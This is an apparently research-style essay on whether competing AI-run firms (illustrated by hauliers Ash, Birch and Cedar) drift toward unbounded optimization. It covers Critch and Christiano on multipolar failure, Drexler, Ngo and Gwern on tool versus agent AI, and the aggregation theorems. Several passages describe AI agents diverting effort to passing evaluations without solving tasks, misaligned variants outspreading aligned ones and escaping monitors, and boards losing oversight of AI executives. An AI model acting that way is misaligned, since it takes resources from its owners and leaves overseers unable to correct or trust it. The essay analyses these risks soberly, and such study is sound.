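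Critch also accepted that the story describes a failure of bargaining, and said he had meant it to. Each board wishes that all the companies would slow down and take more care, but none can risk doing so alone, and they never reach an agreement. Companies find it easier to bargain over simple objectives, such as producing more, than over complicated ones, such as safeguarding human values. The fish farms illustrate this failure better than the Production Web does, because nothing in them is misaligned with its owner. Every farmer who disconnects a filter gets the extra $299 he wanted, but all the farmers end up with nothing.

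Another commenter doubted that bargaining would fail when the stakes were so high, arguing that a handful of governments are powerful enough to force a slowdown and that well-aligned AI advisers would warn their leaders that everyone, including them, was about to die. Critch was less confident, and in 2021 gave a chance of 10 per cent or more that two or more cultures would give up control of their technology in a race that ended in human extinction this century. Critch put the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3 per cent at most. Part of Critch's reason was that each step in such a race might bring too small an advantage to alarm anyone. Governments might well act on a clear threat of extinction, but they are unlikely to intervene in a decision as small as whether a person should approve Birch's quotes.

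### Steady direction and no stopping point

This view's strongest claim is that competition has a steady direction. The search for savings would continue even if someone replaced Birch's agents or managers, or if Birch closed. But competition pushes companies towards whatever customers pay for and the law requires, and people can change both. If the region fined companies for noisy lorries at night, Ash would soon want a routing agent that kept its lorries away from villages.

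The view doesn't depend on a *single objective*, meaning one consistent ranking of outcomes. Alexander says companies are forced to optimize for profit, but each tries to increase its own profit, often at the others' expense. Critch thinks that treating the process as an agent would cause more confusion than it was worth.

Both writers also suggest that the process has no stopping point, but their examples support this less well. The walkers stop when they reach the restaurant, and the farmers have nothing left to disconnect once the last filter is off. For the process to continue, there must always be something new to sacrifice. Alexander expects technology to provide it, as the steam engine did when it made polluting the air profitable. Competition also gives companies a reason to continue that doesn't depend on any particular invention, because a company has to do better than its rivals,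 however well it is already doing. Cedar may have halved its costs in ten years, but if Ash has cut its own by more, Cedar is still losing customers. The search for savings would pause only if none of the three companies could find another, and it would start again when someone sold Ash a better lorry.

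## The view that competition sets the means and owners set the ends

On a third view, competition explains why companies produce cheaply and invest heavily, but their owners decide what the proceeds are ultimately for. Even if Ash, Birch and Cedar never stop looking for ways to make freight cheaper, somebody receives the money they save. Ash's owners might spend theirs on a hospital, a yacht or more lorries.

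Paul Christiano put this case to Critch in 2021, in the comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

### Where the owners would lose the proceeds

Christiano accepted that companies in Critch's Production Web would automate fully even if their AI served its owners. People already work hard and save a lot under competition, but he thought most of what they make still ends up as things people want. They value production for what it brings them. If a company came to value production for its own sake, it would most likely be because someone had handed control to an AI system that did, which is an ordinary failure of alignment.

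Christiano therefore asked at which decision the owners would lose the proceeds. Suppose an AI chief executive has earned Ash a million, and the owners ask for it as a dividend. If the executive serves the owners, it will pay them. It would also warn them if the companies were collectively heading for disaster. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it did to secure electricity for the factories.

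Critch answered that owners lose control when they stop checking the AI executive's decisions. In his scenario, the board at first meets the executive regularly to keep its decisions close to what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the executive to act without them, even after it warns that its decisions will suit them less well. Christiano replied that standard examples of misalignment include a system that keeps people happy from one decision to the next while moving further from what they really want, and one that takes their property and won't give it back. His reply seems right about the dividend, since a board can give up its weekly meetings and still ask for money once a year. It is less clear that it covers harms the directors never think to ask about. Another commenter pointed out that raising a company's share price is not the same as benefiting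 its shareholders, since the company might also harm them, for example by running lorries past their homes at night.

Owners might also give some of the proceeds to the AIs that run their firms. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests that the owner of a successful AI-run corporation might rationally pay its AI a salary by letting it use some of the assets for its own goals. Critch's post quotes a darker version from the research group AI Impacts, in which a man called Bob gets a great business and a misaligned AI gets the future. Bob and the AI both prefer this deal to the alternative, but everyone else is worse off.

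The hardest case for Christiano is one in which no AI disobeys anyone and the proceeds still disappear. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes such a case, in which competing companies replace workers who are also customers. For example, automating a job might save a company 20,000 a year, while the lost wages reduce its profits and those of nine other companies by 3,000 each. Each company gains by automating, but if all ten automate a job, each saves 20,000 and loses 30,000, so the owners end up poorer along with the workers. The paper's baseline model leaves out spending by owners that might replace the workers' spending, although its extensions relax this assumption. These companies need to bargain with each other, but Christiano agreed that a well-aligned system would not automatically be good at bargaining.

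### Owners who save and owners who spend

Critch also argued that entities with no plan for their resources except to acquire more tend to win out over entities that want something else, such as good relationships between parents and children. This argument doesn't depend on owners losing control. Each owner may get what they asked for, but over time those who asked only for growth will own nearly everything.

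If two owners start with equal wealth and earn the same return, compounding continuously, but one consumes an extra 1 per cent of their wealth each year, that owner will have half as much as the other after about 69 years. After *t* years, the spender has e^(−0.01*t*) times as much as the saver, whatever the return, and this ratio reaches a half when 0.01*t* equals the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.693. If the return is 5 per cent and the saver consumes nothing, the saver then has 32 times their starting wealth and the spender has 16 times.

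If the gap is 20 percentage points instead of one, the ratio halves in about 3.5 years. Faster growth could widen the gap this much even if the owner kept spending the same share of their income. At a 5 per cent return, an owner who consumes 1 per cent of their wealth each year is spending a fifth of their income. In a very fast-growing economy the return might be 100 per cent, and spending a fifth of income would then mean consuming 20 per cent of wealth each year. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers it plausible that, at the limit of technology, cognitive labor and physical infrastructure could double in weeks. If the saver's wealth doubled every four weeks and the other owner still spent a fifth of their income, the ratio would halve in 20 weeks.

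In each of these cases the saver's wealth doubles five times in the time the ratio takes to halve, so it makes sense to measure the loss against growth instead of years. Christiano did this in his reply to Critch. He estimated that if owners save 99 per cent on average and one saves 95 per cent, that owner's share of the world's wealth will have fallen by about half once the economy has grown 10,000-fold. This estimate was generous to Critch, because the share falls by only about 31 per cent if wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income that owners reinvest. But few households reinvest 95 per cent of their income. One that spent 70 per cent would have only a fifth as much as one that saved everything by the time the saver's wealth had grown tenfold.

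Christiano added that taxes typically move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than this process takes from them. Countries with low taxes might eventually outgrow the others, but he expected that to be even slower.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI system that receives a salary. Suppose Ash's owners give their AI 1 per cent of the company's wealth, once, and it reinvests everything while they consume 1 per cent of theirs each year. The AI would take about 460 years to become as rich as they are. If the gap between their growth rates were 20 percentage points instead of 1, it would take about 23 years.

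### Costs that compound and costs that don't

These calculations assume that spending grows with wealth, but some human aims cost a fixed amount each year, and others cost something only once. The table gives a spender's wealth as a percentage of a saver's when both start with 100 units.

| What the spender pays | At a 5 per cent return | At a 100 per cent return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit, once, at the start | stays at 99 per cent | stays at 99 per cent |
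| 1 unit every year | falls towards 80 per cent | falls towards 99 per cent |
| A fifth of income every year | halves every 69 years | halves every 3.5 years |

Faster growth means that a firm spending a fifth of its income on its owners falls behind much sooner, but it makes a fixed yearly expense almost negligible. If Cedar's family wants only a comfortable house, good food and schools for the grandchildren, a boom would shrink the share of the company's income needed to pay for them. If the family wants a dividend that grows with the company, Cedar will fall further and further behind a rival that pays none.

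A fixed cost can still ruin someone who starts with little. An owner with 15 units who earns a 5 per cent return makes 0.75 units in the first year. If they spend 1 unit a year, they will run out after about 28 years. How much people own when rapid growth begins therefore matters a great deal.

### Spending later

Christiano thought that preserving human values would require very little sacrifice even over cosmic timescales, and cited a 2012 argument by Carl Shulman, who also took part in the 2021 discussion. Shulman imagined two civilizations spreading through an otherwise uninhabited universe. The Locusts want only to expand, while the Eudaimonians also want to fill the places they settle with people living happy lives, which seems like a serious disadvantage in a race to expand.

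Shulman argued that their goal is hardly a handicap, because the Eudaimonians can expand first and create the happy lives afterwards. Both civilizations would send out self-replicating probes, which need engines, fuel, factories and vast technical knowledge. An instruction to turn to welfare once the expansion is over might add a billionth to the information on board and slow the probe by perhaps a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or about four days at close to the speed of light. Random differences in the distances between stars would matter far more. Mutation need not erase the instruction either, because computers can compare copies and correct errors much more reliably than living cells can.

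The economist Robin Hanson replied that this would work if the Eudaimonians controlled much of the initial frontier and were patient enough to compete as aggressively as everyone else until the race was nearly over. That would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

The argument also depends on the race ending. Because the universe is expanding, probes can only reach galaxies within some billions of light-years, and after that there's nothing to gain from further speed. Shulman accepted that if resources extended forever, even a trillionth would eventually be too much. The freight market has no such limit. If Cedar's family postponed its dividend until Ash and Birch stopped investing, it might never receive one, and outsiders couldn't distinguish it from a family that wanted only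 to accumulate. Whether the system has *no stopping point* would then depend on whether owners ever feel safe enough to spend.

To survive, Cedar needs enough good lorries to carry freight at a competitive price, but it doesn't have to be as rich as Ash. Once Cedar has paid for the lorries, the family can spend what is left without raising the company's costs.

### The early years

Critch accepted that supporting people would cost little in the long run. He disagreed with Christiano about the early years of very capable AI, when he expected entities that sought only power to pull ahead quickly. He described two cultures that both want to preserve human values. One of them develops a group that cares more about efficient business. The group grows too gradually to alarm either culture's leaders, but it makes its own country more productive, which pressures the other country to copy it.

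Christiano asked why this group would win, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest to have more influence later. Critch replied that the easiest way for them to gain influence may be to copy the power-seekers or invest in them. He also drew on a suggestion by Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, that groups with uniform values may coordinate better than groups with mixed values. If so, the parts of each culture that maximize production might cooperate with one another more successfully than whole cultures do.

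To test this, Christiano imagined that the United States and China both have industries that make widgets. For the industries to overwhelm their countries by cooperating, American companies would have to share what they know with Chinese ones. But a company that gives its knowledge away earns less than one that sells it, so competition would discourage sharing. Selling the knowledge for as much as possible would also benefit the United States. Critch replied that companies would still make deals that benefited both sides. Competition would select the parts of each company that bargained best, favoring speed and simplicity, which would leave those parts less concerned with human survival than the company as a whole. How much this matters depends on how much concern for people slows a negotiator down, and Christiano expected keeping human values to be an extremely small disadvantage.

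Critch's point about slow meetings is stronger, because the effect of delays can compound. If human oversight lowers a company's return by one percentage point, the effect on its relative wealth is the same as if its owners consumed an extra 1 per cent a year. And if customers won't wait for a person to approve a quote, the company could close long before compounding matters. Christiano's optimism is more plausible for aims that owners can express through occasional instructions about what to do with the money than for cases where people want a say in how the work is done.

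### Insecure property, unclaimed resources and war

Christiano made exceptions for cases in which a small disadvantage can lead to a disproportionately large loss. When owners only save and spend, one who falls behind keeps everything they have, but if property is insecure, a richer rival may be able to take it. Owners would then have to spend on defence in proportion to what their rivals could spend on attack, and one who had planned to enjoy their wealth later might lose it first. A commenter on Shulman's essay raised the same problem for the Eudaimonians, whose peaceful settlements would need protection from whoever arrived next.

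A race for unclaimed resources is another exception, because whoever comes first may take everything. Ash loses some business if it delivers cheese an hour late, but it may get nothing if it reaches an unowned asteroid an hour late. In the faster version of the Production Web, the three organizations that cover the Earth with factories avoid a war by dividing the planet and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors, leaving people no share. Each organization then expands and fortifies its own sector as fast as it can. *How to make the future better* gives the opportunity to grab unowned resources in the solar system as a reason to work on the governance of space. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists the allocation of such resources among the challenges that institutions may have to meet much faster than they were designed to.

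The last exception is war between blocs that save at different rates. A bloc that invests almost everything may end up with the larger army, even if some of its members would rather have consumed more. Christiano thought it important to consider what treaties people, or AI systems acting for them, would try to make to avoid such wars.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes more general conditions for preventing competition from producing a future that almost no one would have chosen. He gives the rise of agriculture as an example of a great change that competitive pressure caused and nobody chose. A world government, strong coordination between countries, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers could in principle prevent such a future. Each would also make it safer for owners to spend. If defenders had a strong advantage, a bloc that consumed more than its neighbor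 could still keep what it had.

Even without violence, a smaller share matters when people compete for something in fixed supply. An owner who becomes 16 times richer can buy far more food and furniture, but a rival who becomes 32 times richer can outbid them for land.

### Whether AI keeps serving its owners

Christiano's question about dividends assumes that the AI will pay them. Competition gives companies a reason to want such AI, because an agent that diverts resources from its owner's business costs the owner money. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models how far prices limit this diversion. In the model, an AI agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorized task, such as passing evaluations without solving the real problem. When agents everywhere divert more, companies have less useful AI and want fewer workers at the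 current wage. The supply of labor is fixed, so wages fall until companies employ everyone again. Cheaper labor makes the remaining useful AI more profitable, which gives an agent that cares partly about profit a reason to divert less.

This discipline can weaken because diversion also raises the chance of a disaster that hits every company. Such a disaster would reduce profits but not the agent's score on the unauthorized task, so the more likely it is, the less the agent gains from useful work. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. When Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, their central estimates gave a single outcome with relatively little diversion. That result depends on the models' guesses, and prices restrain the agent only because it already values its owner's profit.

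Even if most AI systems serve people, those that don't may spread faster. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, considers AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose aligned variants leave people 10 per cent of their resources and misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 30 per cent of their resources, the expected penalty is 15 per cent, and the aligned variants grow faster. If monitors catch only a quarter, the penalty is 7.5 per cent, and the misaligned variants take over. If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread. In the example with a 15 per cent penalty, misaligned variants would then take over once they made up more than a third of the population.

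This result partly supports Christiano. The penalty only has to slightly exceed the share of resources that aligned systems give up, so if human aims take a thousandth, a penalty of just over a thousandth would protect those aims. An AI that followed Shulman's advice and gave up nothing until later would have no disadvantage, although people would still need food in the meantime. But Mohseni doubts that the share people need can shrink indefinitely, because technology reduces the land, food and energy they require only up to a point.

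*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds another way for alignment to disappear. In its model, AI systems depend partly on people to restore them after shocks, and people can restore only a limited number. As the AI population grows, each system gets less help, which can eliminate alignment even if the systems get no better at restoring themselves. If the population can't keep growing without human help, it eventually shrinks, and alignment may return.

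### Who the owners are

If AI does serve its owners, the outcome depends on who they are. Christiano's argument shows how owners could keep control of their wealth, but a driver at Ash who owns no shares has no such wealth. Mohseni observes that if AI remains a tool, the alignment problem becomes one of how much the people who control it care about everyone else. In one of his calculated examples, a small group controls something that AI needs, such as chips. The group stays better off than it was before AI until the AI hardly needs the group, while the rest of the population comes to depend on the AI's care for them much earlier.

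Wider ownership would help, but the timing matters. If Ash gave its drivers shares before replacing them, they could live on the dividends, and rapid growth would make this easier as long as their spending stayed fixed. If they received no shares until after the boom, they would have to rely on taxes or on the generosity of the existing owners.

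## The view that bounded services will give way to a single agent

So far, Ash's pricing, routing and advertising agents have stayed separate, and people decide what each does next. On a fourth view, competition will end this arrangement. Companies will first remove the people who coordinate the agents, because people are slow, and then merge the agents, because one system does the combined job better. Finally, somebody will give the merged system an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible. If this is right, it matters less whether a group of bounded agents adds up to an unbounded optimizer, because each company will soon have a maximizing agent of its own.

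### Why the services might merge

Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* presents Drexler with a dilemma. More powerful services are harder to ensure are safe, but less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. A routing agent that knows only maps is fairly harmless, but someone has to tell it that cheese can't be left in the sun and that a driver has a hospital appointment on Tuesday. An agent that finds this out for itself has to read messages and work out what people want, which makes it harder to be sure that it will attend only to routes.

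Ngo doubts that complex tasks divide neatly. Writing the critique required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he drew from conversations and reading and revised as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote about them. A powerful AI system might still have separate parts, but Ngo expects parts that people specify, or even understand, to do worse than parts the system learns for itself. Services also need many of the same abilities. If pricing, routing and advertising all require a good understanding of customers, one system that understands them and can learn new jobs quickly may be more efficient than separate services.

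Some of this has happened, since one large language model can now do all three jobs. But sharing a model doesn't merge the jobs. Ash can run one copy to quote a price and another to plan a route, each with its own instructions and budget, and both stop when they finish. Ngo's conclusion follows only if one system also decides what the jobs should be.

He suggests two ways this could happen. In one, an AI gives strategic advice that the chief executive can't improve on, and another AI carries it out, so the company no longer needs the chief executive. The two systems merge into one that decides and acts, and the company may well tell it to maximize shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

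In the other case, every service stays bounded, but something has to choose and combine them for each new task. Ngo calls this an overseer. It would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to follow each plan to its end. If it had a goal of its own, it could use the services to pursue it, and would carry on after each service had finished its small job. Ash's overseer might have the pricing agent undercut Cedar, the advertising agent approach Cedar's customers, and the savings agent find the money to pay for both.

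Drexler would probably divide the overseer into bounded services too, as he does in his cycle of planning, choice, execution and review. The disagreement is then about how much a company loses by dividing the work. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed with Ngo that this was the crux, but was more hopeful. He suggested that even a job as broad as policing might become many smaller ones, such as checking camera footage for people breaking a particular rule.

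### Removing the person who checks

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern explains why competition would remove people from the process. A tool AI works out the best action and shows it to a person, whereas an agent AI takes the action itself. Google Maps is a standard example of a tool because it displays a route that the driver can ignore.

Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one step takes a fraction *h* of the total time, speeding up all the other steps cannot make the whole process more than 1/*h* times as fast. A trading firm in which human checks cause half the delay can therefore at most double its speed by improving its software.

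The law also implies that as software gets faster, removing the person speeds up the work by a larger factor. Suppose a quote takes Birch 20 minutes, ten for the software to calculate and ten for an employee to check. Removing the employee would make quotes twice as fast. If new software calculates in six seconds and the check still takes ten minutes, removing the employee would make quotes 101 times as fast. At some point Birch may make more money without the check, even if a few more quotes contain mistakes.

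People may also stop catching mistakes. In chess played by teams of people and computers, grandmasters first chose most moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players won by choosing well among the computer's suggestions. Gwern writes that from about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made errors that their computers could exploit, such as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare openings before the game.

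Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because an AI that can act can choose what to learn from. A robot arm moving at random will almost never grip anything, so a recording of its movements contains little information about gripping. An arm that tries the movement most likely to work and adjusts based on the result can learn much faster. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself. And an agent can always behave like a tool when acting doesn't help, so with enough experience it should never do worse than one.

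Shah replied that Drexler's services could get most of these benefits separately. For example, Ash's routing agent doesn't have to improve itself if its supplier uses another service to develop a better agent. But Shah, unlike Drexler, also expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services.

Gwern's argument is strong against requiring people to approve every action, but Drexler's model has no such requirement. His services include ones that act, such as a factory robot that welds a door and then stops. Ash's pricing agent could send quotes without anyone's approval and still have nothing to pursue afterward. Gwern shows why companies will let AI systems act by themselves, which is different from giving them a goal that never ends.

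One of Gwern's footnotes describes a system that comes closer to having an endless goal. Google Maps performs a bounded task each time it gives directions, but Gwern assumes that Google constantly tests different versions on users to increase traffic and advertising revenue. The drivers' responses help determine the next version. Gwern calls Google Maps a "secret agent" because the process that adjusts the software has an aim with no obvious limit. YouTube made a similar change openly when it began choosing videos for their later effects on viewers as well as for the next click. Its lead author called the change the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

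A company could therefore end up with something like an unbounded optimizer just by continually adjusting all its services towards the same measure, without merging them or changing any agent's instructions.

### One company and one AI

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, applies a similar argument to whole companies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Large companies have many advantages, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, so companies stop growing at a certain size. Dai expects AGI to remove most of that cost.

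One of the advantages appears when monopolies in different industries merge. Suppose Ash is the only haulier in the region and has to use the only port. Customers would send 100 loads a day if Ash charged nothing, and one fewer for every 1 it adds to the price. The port spends 20 on each load, and Ash has no other costs. If each company sets the price that earns it most, the port charges Ash 60 and Ash charges its customers 80. They handle 20 loads a day and make 1,200 between them. If they merge, the port supplies Ash at cost and Ash charges 60. They then handle 40 loads a day and make 1,600, and customers are also better off because they pay less per load.

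With human staff, the merger might cost more than it gains. The port's manager might exaggerate costs to get a bigger budget. Head office would then have to hire auditors, and the manager would spend time preparing for them. Copies of one AI that all want what the chief executive wants would have no reason to exaggerate. Dai sees no reason, based on efficiency alone, why a single AGI shouldn't control the whole economy. Some governments might put all their country's productive resources under one AI to outcompete other countries.

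Shah doubted this. In his experience, large companies struggled less because people wanted different things than because nobody could easily understand the whole plan. Copies of one AI might still find it hard to tell each other everything they needed to know. Dai answered that the merged company could run its divisions almost as separate businesses and step in only where coordination was worthwhile. Shah also pointed out that monopolies often want to merge already and the law stops them, although neither he nor Dai was sure how the law would apply to monopolies in different industries.

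Shah and Dai disagreed most about countries. Shah thought countries would face less pressure to centralize than companies, because an inefficient company closes while an inefficient country usually survives. Dai thought an inefficient country would gradually lose its influence over the future. But Dai recalled that many Western intellectuals once expected central planning to outperform markets, and took this as a warning about using theory to predict the future.

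If Ash, Birch and Cedar merged under one AI, the group would be much more likely to have a single objective, but it would lose the competitive pressure that kept Cedar searching for savings. Dai's AIs need no explicit utility function and could do what one person wants. That person could decide that freight was cheap enough, unless the merged company faced rivals abroad. So merging services inside each company strengthens the case for an unbounded optimizer more clearly than merging the companies does.

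### Fast tactics and slow strategy

Drexler accepts that people will hand over decisions when speed matters. A person can't guide a missile or trade shares in milliseconds, and a firm or army that insists on using people for such tasks will lose. He argues that strategy is different, because the stakes are higher, there is more time, and it is often unclear what would count as success. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people can choose between them without losing the benefit of its intelligence.

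Human choice does not prevent a fast response either. The United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, but the strategy provides for very rapid action. In an emergency, a leader could choose by instinct from a list of good options. Drexler thinks events will rarely require a completely new strategy faster than that. Mistakes in higher-level decisions would do more harm, and there would be less to gain from handing those decisions over. He therefore expects senior people to keep their authority unless someone more powerful removes them.

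Amdahl's law supports Drexler here. If Ash's owners spend one day a year choosing a plan and everything waits for them, removing them would make the company less than 0.3 per cent faster. The gain would grow as business sped up, reaching about 14 per cent if AI agents did a year's work in a week and the owners still took a day over each plan. The owners could instead meet once for every ten plans, but they would have less control over what happened between meetings.

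The chess players are a more awkward example for Drexler, because they too chose from a list of excellent options, and eventually their choices made the results worse. But everyone knows that chess players want to win. Ash's owners want higher profits without dismissing any drivers, and an AI can't correct that aim the way it can correct a bad move. The example suggests that people will lose their role in deciding how to reach an aim but will still have a reason to choose the aim.

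Shah similarly told Ngo that a person could check an AI adviser's plans without slowing the company much, since the AI would do most of the thinking. Ngo replied that the AI would then be the real chief executive, and the person would be like a board of directors ready to stop it. He added that chief executives are already more like maximizers than almost anyone else, with clear measures of success and a very wide range of possible actions. Shah agreed, but thought people had considerably more control over chief executives than they would have over a superintelligent agent pursuing a long-term goal.

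Boards might give up even that control. In Critch's scenario, directors stop meeting their automated chief executive because rival boards have done the same. Suppose Ash's directors meet their AI executive every Monday, and on a Tuesday a supermarket chain asks for bids by Wednesday night for a year of chilled freight. Birch's executive bids at once because it needs no approval, while Ash's waits for the next Monday meeting and loses the contract. The two boards could agree to keep their meetings, but Critch mentions antitrust law as an obstacle.

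Drexler could answer that the directors should have approved rules for such bids in advance. Those rules would have won Ash this contract. But after the next loss the directors would write a broader rule, perhaps allowing the executive to buy lorries, and later one allowing it to enter new markets. Each rule would be a sensible response to Birch, but together they could leave the directors with few decisions to make.

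The executive might still be doing its best for the people who used to supervise it. Competition has ended their supervision without changing its goal. But if they had told it to expand the company, they might no longer be paying enough attention to tell it to stop.

### Longer tasks and endless ones

AI agents can do much longer tasks than they could in early 2025. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, horizons reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and were doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, the horizon would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by late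 2027 and a working year before the end of 2028.

People are also giving agents longer jobs. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating work to agents, in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. OpenAI designed Codex for software development, but use grew fastest outside that field. The median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much text with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025.

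Agents do less well on companies' actual work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed without help 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They also failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks in one area. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's time horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time was 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's.

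Part of the gap comes from the kind of task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its standard tasks are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. The people whose times serve as the human baseline know little about the project beforehand, so they are more like new hires than experienced staff. Real work often depends on past conversations and unwritten knowledge. This somewhat supports Ngo's doubts about dividing work into separate jobs, since an agent with a narrow job may lack the context to do it well.

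OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. This is close to the division of work Drexler predicted, although the company hopes to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

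Approval of individual steps is disappearing faster. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10 per cent of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week, and someone doing that can hardly read everything each agent does. C.H. Robinson already leaves its customer quotes to an agent. Companies seem to be giving up control over small steps, as Gwern predicted, while keeping control over what the work is for.

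A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent runs, so none of these figures measures whether a task has an end. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an agent could answer Ash's quote requests all year without doing a long task. Rewriting Ash's routing software might take a skilled person 27 hours, but the job ends when the software works.

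The word "open-ended" adds to the confusion because people use it both for tasks that never end and for tasks whose results are hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Designing a test requires judgment, but the task ends when the agent hands over the design. An instruction to keep cutting Ash's costs never ends, even if each saving takes ten minutes to find and is easy to check. C.H. Robinson's Lean AI Engineer, which runs continuously, is therefore closer to Ngo's overseer than an agent with a 27-hour programming job is.

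An end date is still less useful for longer tasks. Suppose Ash's owners hire an agent to run the company for a year on a fixed budget. The task is bounded, but for that year the agent makes the decisions Ngo worried about and has a reason to avoid interruption. If the owners renew the job every January without reconsidering what they want from the company, the end date will hardly limit what the agent does.

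## Whether a group of agents can have one objective

An AI executive that runs Ash for a year can have one objective because Ash's owners gave it one. Nobody gives Ash, Birch and Cedar a shared objective, but they could still pass the first test, a *single objective*, if their combined actions fit one consistent ranking of outcomes. Drexler used economists' results about groups to argue that many agents need not form a single agent. But some of the economists' theorems support the opposite conclusion, and so does an argument about how very capable traders would behave.

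### What a consistent ranking requires

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem turns this test into four conditions on choices between gambles, listed in LessWrong's *VNM Theorem*. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C (transitivity). If it ranks B between A and C, some gamble that yields either A or C must be as good as B (continuity). Replacing part of a gamble with something better must never make the gamble worse (independence).

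Problems with groups usually start with the first two. Completeness is controversial even for one person, who may have no view on whether a better job is worth a longer commute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers think that rationality doesn't require a view on everything. Most decision theorists require only that a person could fill in the missing preferences without contradicting the ones they already have.

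### Three companies vote on a depot

Suppose the three companies plan to share a depot, which could be at the port, by the motorway or at the railway station. Ash ranks the sites port, motorway, station. Birch ranks them motorway, station, port, and Cedar ranks them station, port, motorway. Two of the three companies prefer the port to the motorway, two prefer the motorway to the station, and two prefer the station to the port. Each company's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, like those of the trader with the apples, pears and plums. If the companies vote on two sites and then vote between the winner and the third, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide which site wins.

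Changing the voting rule can't fully solve this. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule can meet all the conditions set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*. The rule must produce a consistent ranking whatever the members' own rankings are, follow the members when they all agree, and not just copy one of them. It must also compare any two options using only the members' preferences between those two.

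Many groups still agree. If the three sites lay along one road and each company always preferred the nearer of any two, the middle company's favorite would win every vote. Arrow's rules also exclude strength of preference, so Ash can't report that it only slightly prefers the port to the motorway.

### Two customers taken as one

Buyers who are each consistent can be inconsistent as a group, even if a market escapes Arrow's problem because companies and their customers mostly trade instead of voting. Suppose a cheesemaker and a brewer each have 60 a month to spend on moving goods. In March a road load costs 2 and a rail load costs 1, and in April the prices are swapped.

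| | March (road 2, rail 1) | April (road 1, rail 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheesemaker buys | 30 road, 0 rail | 24 road, 18 rail |
| Brewer buys | 18 road, 24 rail | 0 road, 30 rail |
| Together | 48 road, 24 rail | 24 road, 48 rail |

The cheesemaker prefers the April loads, but they would have cost 66 in March. The brewer prefers the March loads, but they would have cost 66 in April. So neither has contradicted themselves. Together, though, they spent 120 in March when the April combination would have cost 96, and 120 in April when the March combination would have cost 96. A single customer who made these purchases would have to prefer each combination to the other.

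In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that we can infer little about a group from the consistency of its members. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains their result for people who own and trade goods. At each set of prices, there is a difference between what each person wants and what they have, and these differences add up to a total for the group. Even if every person is a textbook maximizer, only three properties are sure to carry over to the total: it has no sudden jumps as prices change, its value at the given prices is zero, and it depends only on relative prices. If there are at least as many people as goods, almost any pattern with these properties could come from some set of perfectly consistent people.

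A group acts like one consumer only under strict conditions. Its purchases depend only on its total income, for example, only if everyone spends an extra dollar in the same way, however rich they are. Chiappori and Ekeland (2011), in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics*, trace this condition back to 1886. Yariv and Jackson, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, find that many of the utility functions economists normally use, including logarithmic ones, don't meet the paper's conditions. Even an imaginary consumer who buys exactly what the group buys may be a poor guide to what people want. Kirman describes an example in which this consumer prefers one situation and every real person prefers another.

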